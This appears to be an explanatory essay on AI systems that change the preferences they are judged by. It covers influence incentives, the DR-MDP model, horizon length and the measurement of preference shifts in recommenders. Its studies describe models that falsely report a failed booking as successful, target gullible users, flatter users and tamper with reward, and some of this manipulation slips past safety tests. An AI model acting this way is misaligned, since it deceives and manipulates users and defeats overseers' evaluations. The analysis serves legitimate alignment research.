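# When an AI system changes the preferences it is judged by

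## How a system can cause the approval it earns

AI developers rely on human judgment to find out whether their systems work. People click, rate answers, compare drafts or state what they want, and developers count a system as successful when those responses are favorable. This method rests on the assumption that the system doesn't change what its judges want and believe, but its advice, conversation and recommendations often do. A system may therefore get good ratings from people whose idea of a good result it has altered. The problem is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people want. Research on it also draws on an older philosophical debate about adaptive preferences, which are wishes shaped by limited options or outside influence.

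The principal is the person or group whose wishes an AI system ought to serve. The checker judges whether the system did so, and may be an auditor, a developer's test team, a regulator or another AI system. The checker needs a reference standard, meaning the wishes, values or ratings it judges the system's conduct against. A preference shift is any change in what a person wants or how they rate outcomes, whatever caused it.

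*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a woman called Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. So far this is an ordinary change of mind, and the assistant has to go against either her earlier request or her present one. The paper then adds that the assistant's developers had trained it to maximize her future satisfaction. In training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than endlessly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her and supports her old habits, and Alice ends up truly content.

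A checker can treat a user's approval as evidence that the assistant did what she asked, because the two usually go together. Here Alice approves even though the assistant did not do what she asked. Her approval is sincere, and it shows that the outcome suits the person she has become. But it is not evidence that the assistant carried out her request, because she judged by a different standard when she made it and, as Carroll and colleagues suggest, might then have found the result horrifying. This is a self-ratifying endorsement, an approval that exists because the conduct changed the person who approves. The training objective behind it contains an influence incentive, meaning that the best-scoring behavior is one that changes the person.

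### The loop

The system acts, its action changes the person's standard, and the person then judges the action by the changed standard. The score is R_θ(outcome), where R is the rule by which the person rates outcomes and θ is her state of mind. For Carroll and colleagues, θ includes anything that affects her ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their full model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), follows θ and the outside world through a sequence of choices. In a textbook training problem, θ is constant, so the system can raise the score only by improving the outcome. When θ depends on the system's behavior, the system can also raise the score by changing θ.

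A little algebra separates them. Let R₀ be Alice's way of rating things before the assistant acts and R₁ her way of rating them afterwards. Then

R₁(new) − R₀(old) = [R₀(new) − R₀(old)] + [R₁(new) − R₀(new)]

The first bracket is the improvement as the original Alice would see it. The second is the gain that comes from the change in her standard. Suppose she rates her present diet 3 out of 10. Patient encouragement would give her a better diet and leave her standard unchanged. She would rate the new diet 6, and the gain of 3 would all be in the first bracket. Soothing would give her a slightly worse diet, which the original Alice would rate 2 and the soothed Alice would rate 9. The recorded gain would be 6, made up of −1 in the first bracket and +7 in the second, so training on the recorded score would favor soothing over encouragement.

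The sum is only a rough guide. It assumes that a point from the later Alice is worth the same as a point from the earlier one, which nobody has established, and it measures service by the earlier Alice's preferences, which is open to dispute. Still, it shows where the problem is, because the record holds only the total and doesn't separate the approval earned by serving Alice from the approval gained by changing her preferences.

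Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Carroll's co-authors, gave an influential early statement of the problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His example was software that selects social media content to maximize clicks. Russell argued that changing users so that their clicks become more predictable serves this objective better than finding items they like, and he added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum accepted this reasoning in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* but doubted that such changes had already happened. The writer thought that, for the algorithms then in use, noise and the easy gains from showing people what they already liked would probably swamp any gain from changing them. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't remove the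 incentive to change users' preferences.

Russell's own remedy is circular in the same way. He proposed that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what these are, and that it should learn about them from human behavior. If the machine can change that behavior and the preferences behind it, its source of information is no longer independent of it. Russell acknowledges this in a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he lists among the open problems how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to make human preferences easier to satisfy by changing them. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that trying to maximize the realization of preferences is futile unless designers acknowledge that AI can change them. They describe preference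 change as an externality. A platform sets out to change what people do, and because behavior often gives rise to preferences, what people want changes too, even if no one intended it.

### Preferences, beliefs and endorsement

This debate draws its terms from several disciplines, which do not always define them the same way. Franklin and colleagues define a preference very broadly, as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that makes a person like or dislike something. They also report that psychologists use the word more narrowly, so that a desire is directed at one object while a preference compares alternatives. A belief differs from both because it is about what the world is like and can be false. For example, if Alice wants a burger and believes that burgers are harmless, only her belief could be false.

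The word "value" causes more confusion. In a passage that Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell points out that in ordinary speech values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas, whereas in economics and AI the word means roughly how desirable anything is, including pizza. He therefore prefers to speak of preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) keeps "values" for the most abstract of four layers of preference, above short-term wants, practical goals and the commitments that make up a person's identity. These layers help describe Alice, who can crave fries, follow a diet as a means to an end, think of herself as someone who looks after her body, and value health, all at once. An assistant might change only one of these, and saying "her preferences changed" would then be true but wouldn't show which one.

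A reward function is a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes. The term can refer either to a model of how a person rates outcomes, as in R_θ, or to the software that computes a system's score during training. Endorsement is a person's approval of a system's conduct or of one of their own wants. People can also disown their wants, and Franklin and colleagues mention those who notice racist or sexist instincts in themselves and wish they did not have them. They call such preferences about preferences meta-preferences.

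### Three routes to caused approval

The most direct way for a system to raise its own approval is to change what the person wants. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, imagine an automated personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games. This makes the user's wishes easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy, so the assistant's ratings go up. The assistant need not deceive the user, who wants the games and gets them.

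A system can also earn approval by changing what a person believes without changing what they want. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on feedback from users simulated by a second model. In one setting, a user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to rate the assistant lower when it admitted the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, and it earned approval from users who still wanted a ticket and did not have one. Sometimes it instead asked whether the user really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. That reply tries to change the user's wish to travel, so a single training run can teach a model both ways of earning approval.

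It matters whether the system gave the user a false belief or changed their preferences, because a false belief can be corrected. The user would stop approving after seeing the airline's records. Carroll and colleagues' story about Alice doesn't specify which kind of change occurred. If the assistant eased her worries by persuading her that fast food was safe, accurate medical information might bring them back. If she now knows the risks and minds them less, that information won't.

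The remaining route is for the system to learn which people approve easily, without changing anyone. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) summarizes earlier work by Krueger and colleagues on how a system that learns from its users can shift the opinions it meets, either by changing its existing users or by attracting more who are easy to serve. Williams and colleagues found a variant within a fixed population. They simulated users of a therapy-style chatbot, some of whom rewarded it for encouraging harmful behavior, and gave each user a background that hinted at whether they would do so. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to identify and encourage them, while behaving properly with the others. Because the users' gullibility was built into the simulation, the experiment can't show how many real people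 would respond this way, but it suggests that very few would be enough for a model to learn to target them. Comparing each person's standards before and after would not reveal the behavior, because the system sorts people without changing their standards.

### Flattery and tampering with the score

Flattery is a related case. Williams and colleagues also had simulated users ask about politics, and the trained model came to agree strongly with whatever opinion the question revealed, however extreme. Here the system earns approval by exploiting a standard the user already had, θ, without changing it. In practice, flattery and preference change can overlap. Months of agreement may harden an opinion, which is a preference shift, and the chatbot that singled out gullible users mostly encouraged them in what they already wanted to do. A checker can often spot flattery in one conversation by looking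 for agreement that the facts don't support, but has to compare conversations across users to find selective treatment.

Tampering with the recorded score bypasses the person. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyzes systems that interfere with the process that produces their reward. A bug in some versions of a Super Mario game lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable system might use it to set its own score. A system that receives updates to its reward function from the manufacturer might write its own update that always gives the maximum reward. In both cases the score rises without making anyone happier. Alice's satisfaction, by contrast, is recorded accurately, so securing the log against tampering would not help her.

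Some researchers draw the line elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues would count a social media algorithm that influences users' moods to get more "likes" as tampering with its reward process, and Kumar and colleagues treat an influenced user as a corrupted channel, like a faulty sensor. To do so, they stipulate that the true reward is the user's idealized preferences before any manipulation. A designer can write that function down in a simulator, but nobody can write it down for a real person, and the stipulation already assumes which Alice should count. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the influence on people "user tampering" and argue that the known fixes for reward tampering are insufficient against it. Their division seems more useful for a checker.

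### Why the approval record cannot settle the matter

Suppose two assistants each serve a thousand people and each earn nine favorable ratings out of ten. One found out what people wanted and did it, while the other shifted people's preferences toward whatever it could easily supply. Another million ratings would make the average more precise but wouldn't show how each system earned it, so they wouldn't help a checker work out what each system is optimizing. The two systems behave differently only where changing or selecting people is an easier way to win approval than serving them well, so a test has to include those situations.

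A record of what users click on can leave out why they clicked. In an example from Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender shows two students the same three articles about student politics, and both click on all three. One cares about politics, while the other saw friends in the cover photos. The recommender can't distinguish the two students from their clicks, though an article on national politics will probably interest only the first.

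Standard safety tests may not reveal manipulation. Williams and colleagues ran existing evaluations for sycophancy and toxicity on their manipulative models and found that the models often scored no worse than before training. Ratings can also stay the same while a system influences people. In the experiments reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI agent that tailored its arguments to the participant's own situation led people to revise their rankings more often and to move closer to the ranking it argued for. It needed no new evidence to do this. The participants' evaluations of the agent showed no detectable change. Whether their revised decisions were worse is a separate question, but someone who saw only the evaluations would have missed the agent's influence.

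### Why a ban on influence is no answer

A strict ban on AI systems changing what people want would rule out helpful influence along with manipulation, which is, roughly and controversially, influence that bypasses a person's judgment. Carroll and colleagues tried a version of this ban in their model, requiring that the person's preferences develop just as they would have if the system had done nothing (the no-AI baseline). In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this rule was to do nothing. They also note that influence may be the whole point of a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot. Accurate information also changes what people want, by changing the beliefs behind it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy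 theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Probably no one could comply with such a ban anyway. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research finding that asking people for their preferences helps form them. People favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, and after a choice they often come to value the chosen option more. An assistant affects Alice's answer just by asking what she would like for dinner and in what order it should list the options. A system that tried to keep her preferences from changing would affect them more. Tomašev and colleagues warn of lock-in, in which an assistant keeps pulling its user back toward an outdated model of her values and so hinders changes of mind that she has good reason to make.

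*Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a forum review of Russell's book, repeats a question of his that might seem to rescue the ban: would it ever make sense for someone who prefers A to B to choose to become a person who prefers B? Such a choice would be hard to explain if people only had preferences about things like A and B, but they also have preferences about their preferences. Many smokers, for example, wish they did not want cigarettes. Alice could have asked her assistant to help her lose the taste for fast food. If it had succeeded, it would have followed the same three steps as the assistant that soothed her: it would have acted, changed her standard and then earned a high score from the changed standard.

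## Checking whether training rewards changing the person

A checker can look for an influence incentive before anyone uses the system, because the incentive depends on how the developer computes the training score. The checker needs a description of how a person's standard could change and how the score would treat each change. The checker can then work out which behavior scores highest and whether that behavior changes the person's standard. The DR-MDP, which Carroll and colleagues designed, is a way to write such a description.

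### A model of a person who can change

A Markov decision process, the textbook model of training by reward, has states of the world, actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function that scores every step. A DR-MDP, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, adds a set of states of mind, Θ, with a reward function for each.

At step t, the world is in state s_t, the person is in state of mind θ_t, and the system chooses an action a_t. The transition rule T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) gives the probability of each combination of next world state and next state of mind, so one action can change both. Each state of mind θ has a reward function that gives the step a score, R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), even when the person is not in that state of mind. For example, someone can object today to being happily deceived next year, even though they would not mind by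 then.

The model doesn't specify which of these scores should count. The developer decides that by choosing an objective U, which assigns one number to a whole sequence of steps. Training then searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected U. Carroll and colleagues argue that the developer still faces this choice if θ is treated as part of the state of the world, with a single reward function for everything, as in the textbook model. Doing so either amounts to scoring each step by the person as they are at that moment, which is only one of the possible choices, or leaves the choice open.

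Sometimes the choice makes little difference, because a single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. A situation with no such policy is called normatively ambiguous.

To say that a system influenced someone, a checker has to compare what happened with the no-AI baseline. The model represents this baseline by an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. Let ξ^θ stand for the sequence of states of mind the person passes through. A policy π influences the person if

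P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

A policy π influences the person if the person's possible histories have different probabilities under π than under inaction. An objective contains an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

Because the definition says "every", there is no incentive under it if even one top-scoring policy leaves the person as they would have been, though training might still settle on a different top-scoring policy. The definition also covers good influence as well as bad, so it includes tutoring programs. Even a change of appetite can count. Someone who has just eaten breakfast will rate the offer of another one lower, so serving breakfast counts as influence unless the developer's method can separate appetite from preference. A checker who finds an incentive therefore still has to determine what kind of change it favors.

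Someone also has to decide what counts as inaction, which is unclear for a system like a recommender that has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The main example concerns Bob and an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories. Bob starts in his natural state of mind. If the system shows him the material, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it does nothing, he stays in his natural state or returns to it. In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him the material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he wants the system always to show it to him, even if he were to stop being one. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

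Bob scores an act of influence at −100 in his natural state and +100 after being influenced. The scores for inaction come from a companion example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical. In it, an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman called Diana to work out. She scores inaction at +10 in her original state of mind and −100 in her changed one.

Suppose the developer scores each step by Bob as he is when the step begins. This objective is real-time reward:

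U_RT = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Influencing Bob scores −100 on the first step, which converts him, and +100 on each later step. Inaction scores +10 on every step. Influence therefore totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, while inaction totals 10, 20 and 30. Influence is 20 points behind after two steps and 70 ahead after three.

Under final reward, Bob scores everything that happened according to his state of mind at the end. The formula replaces θ_t with this last state, θ_H, where H is the number of steps, or horizon. The natural Bob's objection to being influenced no longer counts, because the influence has changed him by then. Influencing him now scores higher than leaving him alone even over a single step, by 100 to 10.

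| Steps | Inaction, real-time reward | Influence, real-time reward | Inaction, final reward | Influence, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |

Policies that mix influence and inaction never do better here than the better of the two pure policies. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about how long the horizon must be for influence to be optimal under real-time reward. One summary table lists influencing Bob as optimal at every horizon, and another lists it as optimal from two steps onward. Neither matches the payoffs. Diana has the same payoffs as Bob, and her entry matches the main text, where influence is better than inaction only when the horizon is longer than two steps.

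A defender of real-time reward could accept the sums and argue that the system should convert Bob because he gains more than he loses. Like the sum for Alice, this assumes that a point from one self is worth a point from the other. The defender might add that if the natural Bob really objected, he should have given a score far below −100. But if the natural Bob may lower his score until it cancels every later gain, the influenced Bob may raise his in reply, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the two could keep doing this forever.

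Real-time reward can favor influence even when the original person and the changed person agree on what the system should do. In another of the paper's examples, the original person gives 5 points for inaction and 0 for influence, while the changed person gives 25 and 20. Both would rather the system did nothing. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains by turning the person into someone who gives higher scores for everything. If a developer sees all ratings rise, including ratings of things the system had no part in, this is one possible explanation.

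### Which training methods resemble which objective

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement come closest to real-time reward. Each click comes from the user as they are at that moment, and training adds up the clicks over a series of recommendations. A chatbot's objective would also be close to real-time reward if users rated each reply as it came and the developer maximized the total rating over the conversation. If users rated only the whole conversation after it ended, the objective would resemble final reward.

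Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models on people's judgments, is harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as a step. Carroll and colleagues treat each token, or fragment of a word, as a step. They liken RLHF to final reward because raters compare complete responses, and so judge each one after it has affected them. They suggest that RLHF can push a model to win raters over by flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. If a step is a whole reply, RLHF looks like myopic reward, which counts only the rating of the next step.

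They say these resemblances all rest on simplifying assumptions. The system's information must be enough to identify the rater's state of mind, people in the same state of mind must change in the same ways, and training must cover the situations and people the system will meet later. Real training satisfies none of these assumptions exactly, so the learned reward function is almost certainly a mixture of judgments from different people in different moods. They expect such a mixture to create influence incentives too, but this is an informed guess that they don't prove.

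In Bob's case, the person who rates the system is also the person it acts on, but developers often use separate annotators, who read conversations they took no part in. Training then directly rewards influencing the annotators. A habit that wins them over, such as a confident tone, may also influence users, but the checker can't assume that it does.

### Whether a shorter horizon removes the incentive

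Under real-time reward, a system that looks only one or two steps ahead scores best by leaving Bob alone, which suggests a short horizon as an easy fix. Researchers had disagreed about whether short horizons help before Bob's case appeared. According to Carroll and colleagues, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by Krueger and colleagues, argued for keeping systems myopic. Other researchers constructed cases in which a one-step horizon was enough to create an incentive for influence, and work at YouTube suggested that lengthening the horizon could remove some kinds of influence. These findings are compatible because the length of the horizon matters in three ways.

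Training on short episodes limits what a system can do. If changing someone's mind takes ten exchanges, a system trained on episodes of five can never complete the change, so it can't learn that doing so is rewarded. This rules out slow manipulation, but also patiently teaching someone a difficult idea.

The horizon also determines whether influence is worth its cost. Changing a person takes time in which the system could have been earning ordinary approval, and over a short horizon it may never make up the loss. Bob's case works this way, and Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes it. The theorem covers models with finitely many states and actions, no element of chance and two reward functions. The person moves from θ_old to θ_new only if the system takes a particular action in a particular state, and can't move back. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run, s₀ the starting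 state, s′ the state just after the change, and Π₀ the set of policies that never change the person. The theorem's condition is that, for some policy π and some margin ε > 0,

r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max_{π₀ ∈ Π₀} r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_old) > ε

Real-time reward contains an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon if the changed person would, on average, give higher ratings than the original person could ever be brought to give. In that case, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by changing the person.

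The proof uses a policy that changes the person as early as possible and then does whatever suits the new person best. The steps before the change reduce its total reward by a fixed amount. As the horizon grows, that loss per step shrinks toward zero, so the policy's lead over any policy that leaves the person alone eventually exceeds ε per step. A finite model has only finitely many such policies to compare, so past some horizon the policy that changes the person does better than all of them.

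The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case as described, because he recovers when the system stops. If his conversion were permanent, the condition would easily hold, with a long-run average of 100 compared with 10. The theorem doesn't specify how long "sufficiently long" is. If changing someone lost the system 1,000 points and then gained it one point per step, the system would need to look more than 1,000 steps ahead for the change to raise its total.

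A short horizon can also hide the harm that influence does, even though shorter horizons have looked safer so far. Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as a counterexample. A sensational headline gets more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned with the service, which lowers engagement later. As an invented example, suppose clickbait earns 10, ordinary news earns 6, and each later item earns 2 once clickbait has let the user down. A system that looks one step ahead always picks clickbait. Over three steps, starting with clickbait earns 10 + 2 + 2 = 14 and steady news earns 18, so the longer view removes the incentive to start with clickbait. It doesn't make the system honest, though, because a system that knows the session ends after three steps does best by showing news twice and then clickbait, which earns 6 + 6 + 10 = 22.

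YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues describe the test as successful. They also warn that a horizon long enough to reveal the harm of clickbait may be long enough for a system to learn that addicted users return more often. In one model they built to examine this, influencing the user becomes possible at a horizon of two steps but is advantageous only from six to fifteen. In another, which they call contrived, influence is advantageous at every odd horizon and no even one. A checker therefore can't safely assume that a result at one horizon holds at another.

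Another weakness of myopia is that it protects only people who arrive unchanged, as Bob's payoffs show. Suppose a friend has turned him into a conspiracy theorist before he opens the app. Looking one step ahead, the system compares +100 for showing him more conspiracy content with −100 for stopping, so it keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Krueger and colleagues argued that myopia may only keep a system from learning that influence is valuable, and that the training setup can accidentally let it learn this. Carroll and colleagues analyze the problem for a recommender that picks each video by predicting how long the user's whole session will last, as YouTube's did in 2016. It makes one choice at a time and doesn't plan. But its developers deploy it, record how long sessions last, retrain the predictor on that data and deploy it again.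 Each round evaluates the current policy and then improves on it, which is a standard way of solving a long-horizon problem. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender ends up with the policy that a long-horizon planner would have found. In practice the predictions are imperfect, users change for other reasons, and companies filter and reorder what the predictor selects, so nobody knows how close real systems come to that policy. Still, the longest time span in the metric is a better guide to the effective horizon than the developer's description of the algorithm.

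A DR-MDP for one person also leaves out systems that gain approval by attracting people who are easy to please, so the test for an influence incentive would miss them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* gives the example of an outlet whose inflammatory material attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away. Its engagement figures may then improve because the makeup of its audience, P(x), has changed, even though the way any given user responds, P(y|x), has not.

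### Reading an incentive off a causal diagram

Working out optimal policies is practical only for small examples. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proposes a quicker method. The checker draws the system's decision, its score and the other relevant variables as points, and adds an arrow from each cause to its effect. For Bob, one arrow runs from the choice of video to his state of mind and another from his state of mind to the score. If a path leads from the decision through some variable to the score, the system may gain by controlling that variable. The diagram can't show whether it would gain, because that depends on the payoffs.

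Under the 2019 version, a system had an incentive to control a variable whenever it would score higher if it could set that variable at will. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objected that this includes things no system could bring about. A delivery robot would benefit from controlling the weather, but none of its decisions affects it. The later concept, the instrumental control incentive, covers only variables the system can affect through its own decision.

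This is still narrower than an influence incentive in the DR-MDP sense, which also counts side effects, because it covers only cases where changing the person is a means to a higher score. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards a system purely for acting at random. People's states of mind don't affect that score, so the diagram has no path through them and shows no incentive to control them. But random behavior may well change people compared with inaction, and if it does, every optimal policy changes them.

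The difference between rewarding influence and merely causing it matters when a developer claims to have fixed the problem. Some proposals, including path-specific objectives, cut the causal path that runs through the person's state of mind, so that training no longer rewards changing it. The hope is that any remaining side effects on the person will be milder because training doesn't encourage them. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this holds in many real settings, and they cite a simulated recommender from the researchers who formalized the idea. A diagram without that path is good evidence that the score doesn't reward influence, but people may still change.

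The method also depends on drawing the diagram correctly. *Agent Incentives* (2021), a later paper by Everitt and others, gives pairs of diagrams that predict the same statistics whatever the system does but imply different incentives. Only the diagram with the full causal structure shows the incentives correctly, so a developer can't defend a diagram just by showing that it fits the usage data. The basic method is also limited to a single decision, whereas a chatbot makes a new one with every reply.

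### Questions for the developer

A checker can learn much of this from the developer's account of the training signal, provided the questions are specific:

- Who gives the ratings, and do they give them before, during or after the behavior they are rating? If only people who have already been through an interaction judge it, any objection they had at the start may never reach the score.
- Are the raters also the users? If they aren't, what evidence is there that the habits which win over annotators leave users unaffected?
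- Over what period does training add up ratings, and what is the longest period in any metric it uses? Session length and monthly retention both matter here, even if the system chooses one item at a time.
- Does the developer retrain the system on data from its own deployment, and how often?
- What counts as doing nothing, and has anyone measured how users' ratings develop under it?
- Could the average rating rise because people became more generous or because dissatisfied people left?

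Even if the answers reveal an influence incentive, the system may not have learned to influence anyone. The definition describes optimal policies, and real training seldom reaches the optimum. A system also has to happen to find a way to influence people before the score can reinforce it. Language models have found ways to influence simulated users, but Carroll and colleagues consider it an open question whether current recommenders have found harmful long-term strategies. A system without an influence incentive can still change people by accident if it falls short of the optimum.

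## Measuring preference shifts from recommender systems

Finding out whether a system with an influence incentive has changed people's preferences requires measuring those preferences, and researchers first worked on this with recommender systems. Recommenders act on the same person repeatedly, learn from that person's clicks, and leave records of both the recommendations and the clicks. Some preferences are also easier to serve than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give two possible reasons in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A platform may have more content for one taste than for another, and people with a strong taste may engage more than people with a mild one. A recommender that maximizes long-term engagement therefore gets more of it when users drift toward these tastes.

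Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurred in practice. They proposed that developers estimate this influence from records of past use before deploying a new recommender, and then train the recommender to avoid it.

### Inferring preferences from clicks

Nobody can observe a preference directly, so the method starts by assuming how preferences produce choices. It represents a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, u_t, and each item as a list x of the same length. The item's value to the user is the product xᵀu_t, which is large when the two lists point the same way. The recommender shows a slate, or selection of items, and the user picks one with probability

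P(x | slate, u_t) ∝ P(x in slate) · exp(β xᵀu_t)

The first factor is how common that kind of item is in the slate. The number β sets how closely the user's choices follow their preferences. When β is zero, the user ignores their preferences, and when it is high, they nearly always pick what they like best.

A neural network then learns how preferences change. It estimates a user's next preferences from their past slates and choices, and the choice model uses this estimate to predict the next click. Training corrects the network when the prediction is wrong, so the network learns about preferences without direct data on them. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the developer uses it to generate a slate, simulates the user's choice with the network, adds both to the history and repeats. A variant of the method first estimates what a user wanted before they joined the platform, then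 simulates how their preferences would have developed under a different recommender. Developers need this variant because the old system has already influenced existing users.

Estimates of preference shifts depend on the choice model, which is an assumption about how people's preferences determine what they click. Carroll and colleagues consider some assumption of this kind almost unavoidable. Even with one, they note, different estimates of a person's preferences can predict exactly the same clicks. In their tests, a wrong choice model predicted clicks less well, so a developer can partly check a model by how well it predicts clicks.

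### Safe shifts and the distance D

People's tastes change anyway, so a forecast of change is not yet a reason for alarm. Carroll and colleagues did not try to define bad changes. They picked out a few changes that they more or less trusted, which they called safe shifts, and measured how far a recommender's effects departed from them:

D = Σ_t E[x_tᵀu_t^π − x_tᵀu_t^safe]

Here x_t is the item the user chose under the recommender π, u_t^π is what the user wants after using π, and u_t^safe is what they would have wanted under the safe shift. D is the extra value the chosen items have because the user's preferences have moved. It has the same form as the second bracket in the sum for Alice, which was the gain from the change in her standard.

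The simplest definition of a safe shift is no change at all, so that u_t^safe is always the user's initial preferences. This is crude because it flags every change of taste. Another option is to treat natural change as safe. Ideally, this would mean how people's preferences would develop if they could see all the available content and had the capacity to take it in. No one has data on such people, so a recommender that picks slates at random stands in for the ideal and serves as the no-AI baseline. It is imperfect because a random feed isn't designed to steer preferences but still exposes people to whatever the catalog contains. If two-thirds of the catalog is celebrity gossip, about two-thirds of the feed will be too. Whether change under such a feed should be used as a standard at all is a separate question.

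D can be negative, so despite its name it isn't strictly a distance, and a positive value for one user can cancel a negative value for another. It also doesn't capture any preference change that doesn't involve the chosen items. If someone loses interest in opera while watching only cooking videos, D can stay at zero.

### The effect of a penalty

The penalty subtracts a third of each D from engagement. Up to a constant factor, the result is the sum of the chosen items' values under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders with and without this penalty on simulated users whose dynamics they knew exactly. The first three rows below give total value over an interaction, averaged over 1,000 runs, and the last two rows follow by subtraction.

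| Preferences used to value the chosen items | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced by the recommender | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural (random recommender) | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| D from initial preferences | 3.72 | 7.57 | 2.59 | −0.93 |
| D from natural preferences | 3.70 | 8.58 | 3.10 | 0.71 |

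A checker who saw only the first row would rank the unpenalized long-horizon system best, but users would have valued its items at about zero under their initial preferences. The penalty raises the value by initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21 and lowers the value by induced preferences from 7.49 to 5.28. Engagement therefore falls by about 30%, which a company would notice, though the paper calls the loss slight.

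The −0.93 means that the penalized system's items suited its users' earlier preferences better than their later ones. Some of that may be the lock-in that Tomašev and colleagues warn about, and Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences from changing. They also rank the systems by the sum of the first three rows, where the penalized long-horizon system wins by 16.05 to 6.33. But it was trained to maximize that sum, so the win shows only that the training worked.

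A real developer wouldn't know the users' dynamics and would have to rely on the learned network. For the same unpenalized long-horizon system, the network estimated the three values at 5.58, 1.28 and 2.05. These give a D of 4.30 from initial preferences, when the true figure was 7.57, and 3.53 from natural preferences, when the true figure was 8.58. The penalized system still scored better. So the network's estimates could show which of two recommenders shifted people's preferences more, but I would not treat a small estimated D as proof of a small shift.

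Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulated users' preferences to shift. The users followed a rule adapted from economics, by which people drift toward preferences that are convenient given what they expect to be offered. They all started near one point on a circle of possible preferences, and the simulation contained two regions where people choose less randomly and so give more engagement. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setup in which manipulation would increase engagement.

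Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which people change for a different reason. A recommender offers 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each of five invented users has a probability of clicking on each source. For the "strong left" user, these start at 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the others. When users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 0.75.

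The recommender learned to take advantage of this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their political views, then mostly showed them right-wing articles that they rarely clicked on. This provoked them into clicking more on the left-wing articles that followed. Each right-wing article shown to the strong left user reduces expected clicks by 0.3. If eight are enough to reach the limit, the recommender loses 2.4 clicks but gains 0.35 on every later left-wing article, so it is ahead after seven. The policy exploited four of the five users this way, all except the centrist.

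Kasirzadeh and Evans test whether a policy exploits user tampering by comparing it with the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two would recommend anything different, the policy counts as exploiting user tampering. The test is clear-cut, but only a simulation can provide the comparison policy. The two studies assume quite different user psychologies, and in each the long-horizon system learned to exploit the weakness that the researchers had built in. These results make it more believable that a capable system would exploit whatever preference dynamics real people have, but they are not evidence of what those dynamics are.

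### Feed experiments on real platforms

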